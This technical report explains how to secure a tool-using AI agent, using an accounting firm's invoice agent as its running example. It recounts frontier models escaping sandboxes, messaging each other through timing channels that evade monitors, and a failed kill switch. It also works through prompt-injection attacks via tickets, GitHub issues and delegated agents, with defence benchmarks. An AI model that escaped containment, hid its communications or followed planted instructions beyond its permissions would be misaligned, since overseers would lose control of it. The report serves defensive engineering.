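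Cohen and colleagues recommend that a tool ask for approval before an agent creates or changes anything the host will run automatically. They also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote. Making the settings files read-only is simpler, but an agent whose job is to change the build process will need an exception.

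The accounting firm faces a milder version of the problem. If the script produces a spreadsheet, the accountant will open it on an ordinary computer, where its macros or formulas may run or fetch outside data. The harness can avoid this by accepting only a plain table with fixed columns, checking that each amount is a number, and building the spreadsheet itself. It should also refuse links in the output folder, because a link may point to a file elsewhere on the host.

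### What OpenAI changed

Between July and November, OpenAI repaired much more than the package service. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company now uses from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

**Network access.** In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected research sandboxes. Under its August plan, high-risk jobs could not reach the internet directly or through another service. At most, they could use a controlled service that supplies cached web content. In October, OpenAI ended live internet access for frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Models now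 practise browsing and searching on offline copies of web pages.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster of computers have separate network rules, and a compromised job should not be able to change either set. By November, OpenAI had described three layers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine around it, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The layers help only if they fail independently. A package service that sandboxes could reach through all three layers would defeat them all, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

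OpenAI tests its training environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Agents in separate microVMs also exchanged messages without a network or shared writable files. They could do this because the microVMs shared a physical machine, so activity in one affected timing in the other.

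机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese article on the tests, reports that most of these channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, researchers also told the agents which channel to try or how to encode the message. At the accounting firm, such a channel would need a cooperating program in both clients' sandboxes. The firm could rule this out by running different clients' sessions on different physical machines.

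**Halting jobs.** OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the July attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents' activity in the package service, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. In September, monitors detected the DNS problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

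OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since built to stop any research job that runs a model. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It operates where the models run, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. Monitors can also pause a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

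Stopping the agent limits how long an attack lasts but cannot retrieve data that has already left the sandbox, and a script can upload a month's invoices in seconds. Programs that the model started earlier may also keep running after it stops. For the invoice agent, a stop command should destroy the sandbox and cancel the session's credentials as well as stop the model.

OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach, and its own tests support that caution. Most businesses cannot afford tests on that scale, but they can copy the cheaper measures, such as removing network access a job does not need.

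### The invoice agent's openings

The design below assumes that the script only reads the ledger. The harness writes the new entries through a separate tool call, which a gateway checks.

| Opening | Why the agent needs it | Limit | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices going in | The script has to read them | Read-only copies of client A's invoices for the month | Planted text can still mislead the model |
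| Software libraries | The script uses them to read files and add up amounts | Fixed versions in the sandbox image, with no package service | A library may have been malicious when the firm installed it |
| Internet and DNS | It does not need them | No direct route out, and the proxy does the one permitted lookup | A flaw in the proxy or the isolation could open a route |
| Ledger service | The script looks up account codes | The proxy allows this destination only, and the service cannot start outside connections | The script can request codes that the job does not need |
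| Ledger credential | The ledger service requires one | The broker holds a read-only token for client A that expires in minutes | The script can misuse that permission during the session |
| Results coming out | The accountant needs the totals | The harness accepts fixed columns and builds the spreadsheet itself | An amount or supplier name may be false |
| Stop command | Staff must be able to end a session | The harness stops the model, destroys the sandbox and cancels the token | Data that left before the command is gone |

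## Send every tool call through a gateway

Once the script has totalled the invoices, the accounting agent still has to write the entries in client A's ledger. The sandbox can't screen that request, because writing to a ledger is part of the agent's job, so the gateway checks whether each entry is allowed. For this to work, the gateway must be able to identify the session that sent the call, and it must be the only route to the ledger.

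### One ledger entry, step by step

Suppose the model outputs a call to the ledger tool with a client, a supplier, a date and an amount. A gateway could handle it in eight steps:

1. It identifies the session and the user. The harness connects with a credential for this session, and the gateway looks up the record that the harness made when the accountant opened client A's file.
2. It checks that the session may use the tool. An invoice session might need one tool that reads invoices and another that writes entries, so the gateway refuses everything else.
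3. It validates the arguments. The amount must be a number, the date must exist, and the call may not contain extra fields.
4. It applies the policy. The client in the call must match the client in the session record, and an unusually large amount may need the accountant's approval.
5. It attaches a credential for the ledger service, which neither the model nor the sandbox ever holds.
6. It sends the call, with a time limit.
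7. It filters the result. If the ledger service returns client A's whole account, the gateway passes on only the number of the new entry.
8. It records the call, the decision and the outcome.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Since Model Context Protocol removed sessions in July, a server that has to remember something between calls gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The project's maintainers found that this works better than session data the model can't see. But the model could copy another session's handle from an invoice it reads, so the gateway must check that the handle belongs to the session making the call. Each request also names the program that sent it, but the program fills in that name itself, so the gateway can't treat it as proof of identity.

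Similarly, in the second step, authorising a call from the tool name in its header is safe only if the gateway or the server checks that the body names the same tool.

The record in the last step is better evidence if nobody can quietly edit it. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gateway in the kernel of an experimental operating system that links its records with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

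hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the gateway could still rebuild the whole chain, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Son's chain also starts over whenever the machine restarts.

### When the gateway refuses or breaks down

Besides allowing or refusing a call, a gateway can hold it for a person to decide. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that does this. While a call is on hold, the agent runs no other tools and the model produces no further output. The agent's software checks every two seconds whether a reviewer has answered and stops waiting after five minutes. A builder should treat no answer as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker could get a call through when no reviewer is available.

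The same rule applies when the gateway fails. Son's gateway uses a language model to judge whether a call looks dangerous, and if that model is unavailable, the gateway blocks every tool call on the machine until the model recovers. This approach, called failing closed, protects the data but stops all work, which on a shared service means every customer's work. The operator can reduce that risk by running several copies of the gateway. The July revision of MCP makes this easier because any copy of a server can now handle any request.

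A failure halfway through a call is harder to handle. If the gateway crashes after the ledger accepts an entry but before the agent receives the confirmation, the agent will probably try again and enter the invoice twice. The gateway should record its decision before it sends the call, and give each call a unique number so that the ledger service can recognise a repeat.

### Closing the other paths

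Many safety checks for agents are libraries that run inside the agent's own program. As Son points out, other code in that program has the same privileges as the library, so it can skip the check, replace it or change its result. Aegis partly shares this weakness. A separate server makes the decision, but only when the agent's software requests one, and Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not protect against calls made outside the software it has modified.

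The accounting firm can close most other routes with the barriers it already has. The sandbox's network rules block direct connections to the ledger service. Only the gateway and the credential broker can obtain ledger tokens, so a script that found another route would have no token to present to the service. The script's read-only lookup of account codes is a second permitted path, and the broker must check it against the same session record.

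Local tool servers are easy to overlook. An MCP server can run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages with it directly. For servers set up this way, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells developers to take credentials from the environment instead of following its authorisation procedure. Tool calls may then never pass through the gateway, and the agent's code may be able to read the server's credentials. The firm should run the server behind the gateway, where code in the sandbox can't reach it directly.

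To find missed paths, a builder can list every way the agent can reach the rest of the system and check which ones the gateway controls. The first version of Son's *Governed MCP* claimed that its gateway mediated all 123 paths. But in July 2026, Son withdrew that claim and published a new count, in which 43 of 59 paths went through the gateway.

| Type of path | Total | Through the gateway | No check needed | Unprotected |
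|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions open to sandboxed agent code | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 unmediated paths only read descriptive information or touch nothing that needs protection. Without those ten, the gateway covered 43 of 49 paths, or 88%. This still falls short of complete mediation, because an attacker needs only one open path. The six unprotected paths are system calls, including some that store and fetch data or send and receive messages. Son plans to bring all six under the gateway.

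The count also depends on the list being complete. Son's test program checked the paths its author had identified, during a single run of the machine. A flaw in the kernel, or in the compiler that keeps agent code confined, would open a path missing from the list. The firm can look for such paths by comparing the ledger service's log with the gateway's and broker's records, since a ledger request with no matching record arrived by another path.

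### When the tool server does not know who asked

Even when a call passes through the gateway, the identity of the person who made it can be lost. A tool server usually logs in to the service behind it under its own identity, so the ledger service can't identify the accountant who made the request. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call the resulting flaw caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*.

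Suppose that on Monday a senior accountant authorises the firm's ledger server to fetch the ledgers of clients A and B from the ledger service. On Tuesday, a trainee who may see only client A's ledger asks the same server for client B's. The server still holds Monday's authorisation, so it fetches the ledger, even though nobody has stolen a password and the ledger service has worked correctly. Some servers are worse and never check authorisation at all. Safe servers tie each authorisation to the caller and require new authorisation when someone else makes a request.

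Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software traced the code from each tool call to any sensitive operation, looked for an authorisation check along the way, and ran the tool when the code alone was inconclusive. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) either lacked authorisation or reused an earlier authorisation without tying it to the caller.

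The software makes mistakes, so the true share could differ from 46.4% by several points. In a sample of 100 projects that the researchers checked by hand, its recall for authorisation was 92% in Python and 90% in the other two languages. A stranger also couldn't exploit every one of these servers, because an attacker has to be able to send calls to the server, and a server that only one person can reach has no second caller whose requests could be confused with the first's. About 85% of the servers came from projects with few followers, but popularity is little protection. In a separate look at 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the researchers found authentication flaws in eight that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

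Huang and colleagues blame the way developers build servers, not the protocol. The current MCP rules would indeed prevent much of the problem, but authorisation under them is still optional. They use OAuth, a common standard in which a user lets a program act with a limited token instead of a password. For a server that adopts them over a network, the main requirements are these:

| Rule | What it prevents |
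|---|---|
| The client sends a token with every request | Later callers relying on an earlier login |
| The client names the server for which it wants the token, and the server rejects tokens issued for any other service | Someone reusing a token from a different service |
| The server does not forward the client's token and uses a separate one for the service behind it | The service behind it accepting a token meant for someone else |
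| If a token is valid but too narrow, the server refuses the request and should name the missing permissions | Clients asking for broad permissions in advance |

The ban on forwarding tokens comes from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). According to the project's *Security Best Practices*, a server that accepts tokens meant for other services and passes them on can become a confused deputy. But a server could follow the rule by using a separate token and still use that one token for every user. The builder has to make sure that the token for the ledger service belongs to the person who made the call.

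A gateway can become a confused deputy too. If it connects many client programs to an outside service under its own single identity, the service can't distinguish them. The rules therefore require the gateway to get the user's consent for each newly registered program before forwarding a login request.

None of this stops the supplier, because the accountant's token is genuine and covers both clients, and a permission such as "read files" isn't limited to one client's files. Requests for missing permissions also need care. Client software normally keeps its old permissions when it requests a new one, so permissions tend to accumulate during a piece of work, and a planted instruction may have prompted the request. The gateway can cap the permissions available in a session, and a token that covers only one client limits the damage further.

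### What the checks cost and what they catch

Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, checks it against 22 patterns typical of known attacks, and then applies the operator's own rules. Yuan and colleagues ran 1,000 calls through it on a local machine and measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That adds about 1.7 seconds to a task with 200 calls. The table compares this delay with that of Son's gateway, with and without its language model.

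| Check | Delay per call | Delay for 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Son's rules and log, without the model | 0.011 ms | 0.002 s |
| Aegis, median | 8.3 ms | 1.7 s |
| Aegis, if every call were as slow as the slowest 1% | 23.1 ms | 4.6 s |
| Son's gateway with a 7-billion-parameter model | 358 ms | 72 s |

A gateway on another machine would add network time, but the delay from ordinary rules is still hard to notice when a model takes seconds to choose each step. Son's model check causes a noticeable delay on a busy service, because the gateway can process only about 2.8 calls a second and the rest wait in a queue.

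Wrong refusals are likely to cost more than the delay. Aegis refused 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate a 200-call task would suffer 2.4 wrong refusals on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.988²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because all six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembled an attack pattern. An agent that never writes such queries might have no trouble, while one that writes them all day would need an exception for that tool.

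Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in its test. Yuan and colleagues assembled them from documented techniques, and the patterns match techniques of the same kinds, so the result is little evidence of how Aegis would handle new attacks. It is even less evidence for the case of the supplier's invoice, because a call for client B's ledger is well formed and contains nothing that resembles an attack. Without a rule that compares the client with the session record, Aegis would probably let the call through.

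Son argues that rules alone are not enough, citing results on 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled. The gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls with the language model, but only 10 without it. The published scores imply that both versions refused nine of the 64 harmless calls. The model clearly helps to judge whether a command is destructive, which is hard to define in advance. But a rule can check whether a call names the right client, which avoids relying on a model that planted text might mislead.

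### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal information, because the model reads it like any other result. Suppose the supplier wants to know whether a competitor is also a client of the firm, and plants an instruction to open the competitor's ledger. If the gateway answers "not permitted" for real clients and "not found" for everyone else, the refusal reveals whether the competitor is a client, even though the agent never sees a ledger. The agent can then include this in a routine message.

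*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this pattern and explains why systems that track data can miss it. These systems label the data a tool returns and follow the labels, but a refused call returns no data to label, even though the refusal itself can reveal information. One answer reveals little, but an agent can learn more by trying a whole list of names.

Chinaei's remedy is a monitor called ARM, which records each refusal as an event and links it to the next tool call. ARM can't detect whether the refusal influenced the model, so it treats every refusal as if it had and blocks the linked call. Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-made scenarios: one with this kind of leak, one with untrusted data that had passed through another tool, and one with untrusted data in a single field of a record. ARM blocked all three, each in less than a millisecond, while a simpler tracker that Chinaei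 wrote for comparison missed them all.

Chinaei did not measure how often ARM stops harmless calls, but the rule seems likely to stop many. The published algorithm treats every refusal the same way, including those that ARM itself issues. One mistaken refusal could therefore block the next call, and that refusal would block the one after it. If a builder avoids this by counting only the first refusal, a leak that comes a few steps later gets through. A more practical design would apply the rule only to calls that send something outside the firm, and ask the accountant about those.

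The firm can remove most of the signal more easily by giving the model the same answer whether a ledger doesn't exist or the session may not open it. Staff can read the full reason in the log. Hiding the reason from the model conflicts somewhat with the MCP practice of naming the missing permissions, which helps a legitimate client recover, but the gateway can act on those details without showing them to the model. The gateway can also end a session after several refusals, since nobody entering client A's invoices needs to try one ledger after another.

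### How gateways present tools to the model

Many gateways also collect tools from different servers and show them to the model. A flattened gateway gives the model every tool and its description at the start. A hierarchical gateway starts it with a few search tools, which it uses to find the others when it needs them.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GATEWAYBENCH*, compared four flattened and three hierarchical gateways, all in their default configuration. Each gateway handled 150 ordinary tasks and 300 attack tasks in customer management, finance and travel. The direct injections were in the user's own prompt, and the indirect ones were in a tool's description or in data that a tool returned. These are the averages with GPT-5.4:

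| | Flattened | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |

Nearly all the difference in the last row comes from hostile tool descriptions. A flattened gateway shows the model every tool description, so a malicious one can influence the agent even if the task never needs that tool. For hostile data returned by the environment, the two designs differed by about three points or less, and the averages imply that roughly a third of those attacks succeeded with either. The supplier's invoice is hostile data of this kind, so choosing a hierarchical gateway would give the firm no added protection against it.

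The hierarchical design does not reliably defend against hostile descriptions either. These attacks succeeded at rates ranging from about 20% with Bifrost to 41% with Enkrypt, although both gateways are hierarchical. Bifrost did well partly because it shortens long descriptions to save tokens, which happened to cut off the malicious text. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

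A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent works poorly. With the older GPT-5.1 and the same agent software, only 19.6% of indirect injections succeeded through hierarchical gateways, but the agents completed just 47.5% of ordinary tasks. They often failed to find and call the right tool, whether the user or the attacker wanted it called.

Token use and speed are stronger reasons to choose between the designs. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, flattened gateways used about 233,000 tokens per turn and took 64 seconds per task, while hierarchical ones used 12,600 tokens and took 39 seconds. With none added, flattened gateways were faster, at 21 seconds per task against 30. An invoice agent needs so few tools that the firm can give the model a short fixed list. The gateway can store a fingerprint of each approved tool description and refuse the tool if its description changes.

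GatewayBench's attack rates show that an organisation gains little from installing a gateway and keeping its default settings. They don't measure what a well-configured gateway can stop, because GatewayBench did not test identity checks or access policies.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Even good rules can fail if the gateway applies them to one call at a time. For example, one tool may save a file and another may later run it. If the gateway checked only the file's name on the second call, it would find nothing wrong.

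Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched for such combinations in 10,121 MCP servers. Their software produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved a chain of tools. Most of the 27,123 reports remain unconfirmed, but in a sample from 100 servers, the researchers reproduced 19 of 20 chain reports by hand. When they ran only the last step of each of those 19 chains, none had the harmful effect.

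A gateway is well placed to control chains of tool calls because it handles every call in the session, while each tool receives only its own. It can record that the agent has read a stranger's document and then block outgoing mail, or it can carry labels like those in FIDES from one call to the next. Both require a session history that is available to whichever copy of the gateway handles the next call.

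Sending every tool call through a gateway lets the firm enforce its rules in one place and record what the agent tried to do. The firm still has to write a rule that keeps client A's session out of client B's ledger.

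## Write access rules that stop privilege escalation

A gateway can compare the client named in a tool call with the client in the session record, but only if someone writes a rule requiring the check. The rules need to stop a stranger from using the accountant's permissions through text the agent reads, while still letting the agent enter invoices. Two demonstrations from 2025 show the risk of relying only on the user's ordinary permissions.

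### A support ticket and an access token

In Atlassian's Jira Service Management, outsiders file support tickets and a company's staff answer them. Through Atlassian's MCP server, staff can ask an agent to summarise a ticket or draft a reply. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, demonstrated an attack that starts when an outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions. When a support engineer had an agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions using the engineer's permissions. It fetched internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. This was a proof of concept, not a known breach.

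The engineer was allowed to read the data and answer the ticket, so checking the engineer's permissions would have allowed both steps. Atlassian tells customers that these agents act with the user's existing permissions.

The other case involved GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. A planted issue led the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish details from them, including the user's salary, in the public one. Maheshwar's *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (2025) attributes the leak partly to an access token that covered far more than the job needed.

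Invariant Labs found no bug in GitHub's server code and proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent could still read the planted issue but could not then open a private repository. For the Atlassian case, Willison (2025) recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker might be able to see. The two rules stop the attacks at different steps, and neither depends on the model recognising the planted text.

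GitHub later added a setting called Lockdown mode, which in public repositories shows the agent only content from users who can change the code. This removes most strangers' text, but also the genuine bug reports that many projects want their agents to read. According to GitLab's 2026 advisory on GitHub's MCP server, a server shared by several users ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. The fix is to run each check with the credentials of the person making the request.

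Atlassian's server now has separate routes for reading, writing and destructive operations, with a confirmation step. But a product setting may cover less than its name suggests. PromptArmor later found that turning off web search in Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, still left the agent a tool for opening web pages, which could leak data. A rule that refuses every tool not on an approved list would have blocked that tool.

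### Kinds of escalation

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give a definition that covers both cases. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request *q*. An agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action τ for which

τ ∉ T_q

An action here is a tool call with its arguments, or a message to another agent. The definition of escalation is stricter than a check of the user's permissions. An agent that opens client B's ledger while entering client A's invoices has escalated its privileges, even though the accountant is allowed to open both ledgers. No software can determine T_q in advance, so every access rule approximates it.

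| Kind of escalation | Example at the accounting firm | What a rule has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider to user | A supplier's invoice makes the agent fetch client B's ledger | Whether this session's job needs that ledger |
| User to administrator | A trainee asks an agent with an administrator's login for access to every client | The rights of the person asking, not only those of the agent |
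| Tool to tool | Text from a currency-conversion tool makes the agent send mail | Which results the agent received before the call |
| Agent to agent | An agent that may only read invoices asks the payments agent to pay one | The permissions of every agent in the chain |

Ji and colleagues demonstrated privilege escalation in a simulated smart home, where a guest who was allowed to leave messages got the owner's agent to open the front door. The attack worked against SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injections, because the owner's request and the guest's text were in the same context.

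### Rules for a single call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules. A rule either allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. In simplified notation, the accounting firm could write:

```
allow write_ledger when { client == "A" and amount <= 5000 }
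```

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `write_ledger(client="A", amount=340)` | Permit | Both conditions hold |
| `write_ledger(client="B", amount=340)` | Refuse | The client is wrong |
| `read_ledger(client="B")` | Refuse | No rule allows this tool |

The harness fills in "A" from the session record. The rule still permits a false amount of up to 5,000, and because it applies to each entry separately, a supplier could get a false invoice for 9,000 through by splitting it into two.

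Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The model may propose changes as the agent works. If the agent finds that all of this month's invoices come from two suppliers, the model can narrow the rule to those two. But an instruction planted in the data might make the model propose a rule that allows outgoing mail.

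Progent distinguishes these cases without judging anyone's intentions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ the proposed rules. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically adopts new rules if they allow nothing that the old ones refused. Any other change needs approval. The set of permitted tool calls therefore cannot grow without approval, even if planted text completely controls the model that proposes the changes.

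Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of injection tests, 70.3% succeeded without Progent and 3.9% with it. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. These figures come from a deliberately careless set-up that approved every proposed expansion. With the initial rules and no updates, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

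The AgentDojo set-up also let agents freely use read-only tools that the researchers considered non-sensitive. If a firm copied this set-up and classed reading ledgers as non-sensitive, an agent in client A's session could read client B's ledger.

Progent cannot stop an attack that needs only the tool calls the task requires, such as one that persuades an agent to prefer one hotel over another. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their tests.

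### Rules for a chain of calls

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, examines the path that led to a tool call. It keeps a graph of the current task, with the user, agents, tools and databases as nodes and the information passing between them as arrows. Each tool is labelled with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or come from an unchecked source. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, meaning the system enforces rules that the agent can't change.

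One of its rules blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows a read of unchecked external data, whatever happened in between. It would stop the Atlassian attack if the labels marked tickets as unchecked and replies as sensitive. But it would also stop the invoice agent from making the ledger entry that the accountant requested if the firm labeled invoices as unchecked external data. If the firm labels them as local because the files are on its own disk, the rule doesn't apply, and a planted line can influence the next call. The firm would need a narrower rule, such as one that allows ledger entries for client A after the agent reads an invoice but blocks outgoing mail.

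SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% for an unprotected agent to 0%. It also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, including attacks using poisoned database entries, which had succeeded in 50% to 80% of trials. A system that refused every request would also score 0%, so the effect on legitimate tasks matters. Ji and colleagues measured this on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks that involved writing health data or booking an appointment after consulting Wikipedia.

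Switching on its memory component reduced the share of correct tool calls in two-tool tasks from 74% to 50%, although the share rose slightly in single-tool tasks and those with three or more tools.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, whereas Progent refuses it. If a builder forgets a rule, SEAgent leaves a security gap, while Progent interrupts the agent's work. The interruption is safer when the agent handles customers' ledgers. A builder can get the benefits of both systems by combining a list of permitted calls with rules about which calls may follow others.

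### Rules that follow untrusted data

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that splits the work much as CaMeL and FIDES do. A trusted agent has the user's full permissions but sees only placeholders for outside data. An untrusted agent reads the actual data, but its weaker access token opens only public or harmless resources.

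Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) alerts the user when a placeholder appears in the final answer or in a call that the untrusted agent would not have been allowed to make. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent tries to treat outside text as instructions, for example after a user has asked it to follow an installation guide. The alert shows the text, its source and where it would go.

With GPT-4o, at least one attack succeeded on 81% of AgentDojo tasks against an ordinary agent and on none against PFI. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever PFI raised an alert, because the user might refuse. PFI completed 62% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the ordinary agent, and took 63% longer. About three quarters of the lost tasks they analysed failed because the model mishandled placeholders. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such errors.

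PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo, while an agent that asked before every tool call raised 4.11. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data enters a privileged call, even if the data is harmless. Every amount in client A's ledger comes from an invoice, so an accountant with 200 invoices would get at least 200 alerts that count as correct. The accountant could choose to always trust a supplier's data, but PFI would then stop warning about that supplier.

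| | Progent | SEAgent | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The tool and arguments of one call | The path that led to the call | Untrusted data entering a privileged call |
| What it does by default | Refuses the call | Allows the call | Treats tool results as untrusted |
| AgentDojo attacks, before and after | 39.9% to 1.0% | 39.1% to 0% | 81% to 0% of tasks, on a modified version |
| What the result assumes | A reviewer who approves every expansion | Correct labels, which people checked | A user who rejects every harmful alert |

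For the invoice agent, the Progent rule is the best starting point because it directly specifies which client's ledger the session may change. Tracking where data came from is most useful when a permitted call can send data to an outsider, as a reply to a support ticket can.

### When one agent delegates to another

Delegation can defeat a rule that checks only the last agent in the chain, because the payments agent is allowed to pay invoices even if the agent asking it is only allowed to read them. Ji and colleagues built an example in AutoGen, a framework in which several agents share messages. A search agent from an unverified source had hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did and carried out the request.

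SEAgent traces the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock. One of its rules blocks any call above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier on the path, so the door stays shut. This was a single demonstration. In the larger multi-agent test, Ji and colleagues switched off the rules and measured only speed, cost and task completion.

A builder can prevent much of this by making authority shrink at each handover. If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are the sets of calls permitted to each agent in the chain, the last agent should be able to make only the calls in

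A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

and only for the user who started the work. An agent that may only read invoices could then ask the payments agent to look up a payment but not to make one. The rule is too strict when the purpose of delegation is to reach a tool that the coordinator lacks. In that case the user's original request should grant the extra permission, and the harness should pass it along separately from the agents' messages so that an agent can't add to it.

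Shi and colleagues applied one set of Progent rules to a group of agents, a coordinator and six specialists, that all worked for one user. The rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. The researchers recommend separate rules for each agent when the agents serve different users or need very different permissions, such as when a firm's agents work for different clients.

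### When a harmless call hides a harmful operation

All these rules are based on a tool's name, arguments, labels or inputs. They don't account for what the tool's own code does once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that correctly checks whether a proposed code change is well formed and returns the expected answer, but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and the result both look harmless, so neither gives a gateway grounds to block the tool.

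The deletion still has to go through the operating system. AgentBouncer therefore intercepts the system calls a running tool makes, and allows or refuses each one before the kernel carries it out. If it refuses the deletion, the tool gets an ordinary "permission denied" error and the rest of the check can continue. Network traffic goes through a proxy that can inspect the address and content of each web request.

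A single coding task produces about 28,000 of these decisions. AgentBouncer settles nearly all of them using a prepared list of 60 harmless kinds of access and a record of its earlier decisions in the same task. It sends the rest, about eight per task, to a language model, along with the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the requested operation. The model judges whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe operations, and requires more confidence that an operation is safe when the operation seems less necessary.

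This lets the same operation have different outcomes in different tasks. Adding a line to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal makes sense if the user asked to change the terminal's settings, but it is suspicious if they asked to correct some documentation.

Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent: planted instructions, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a repository whose tests or code trigger the attack. They paired each attack with a real programming task from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They also ran the same agent without protection and with five other defences.

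| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls it caused to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.41% | 71.47% | |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | A model checks the initial request | 84.12% | 75.29% | |
| Drift | Models compare tool calls with a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | A model reviews operations after they happen and stops the program | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
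| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | A model checks each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentBouncer | A model checks system calls before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer's task rate is higher than the unprotected agent's by about one task in 85, a difference that is probably chance. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped almost as many attacks only because it refused most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel monitored many of the same operations as AgentBouncer, but 24 attacks did their full damage before it could stop the program.

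The protection added 47 seconds and 0.36 US cents in model fees to an average task, which would otherwise take about a minute. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost. A 47-second delay hardly matters for a coding agent that works unattended, but it would annoy someone waiting for an answer.

Because the judge is itself a model, AgentBouncer's protection is statistical. Thirty-six attacks succeeded, mostly ones that looked innocent at the level of a single operation, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Two of them got through because AgentBouncer had reused an earlier decision too broadly. If an attacker could repeat an attack with a 10.59% chance of success, and each attempt were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability

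1 − 0.8941¹⁰ ≈ 67%

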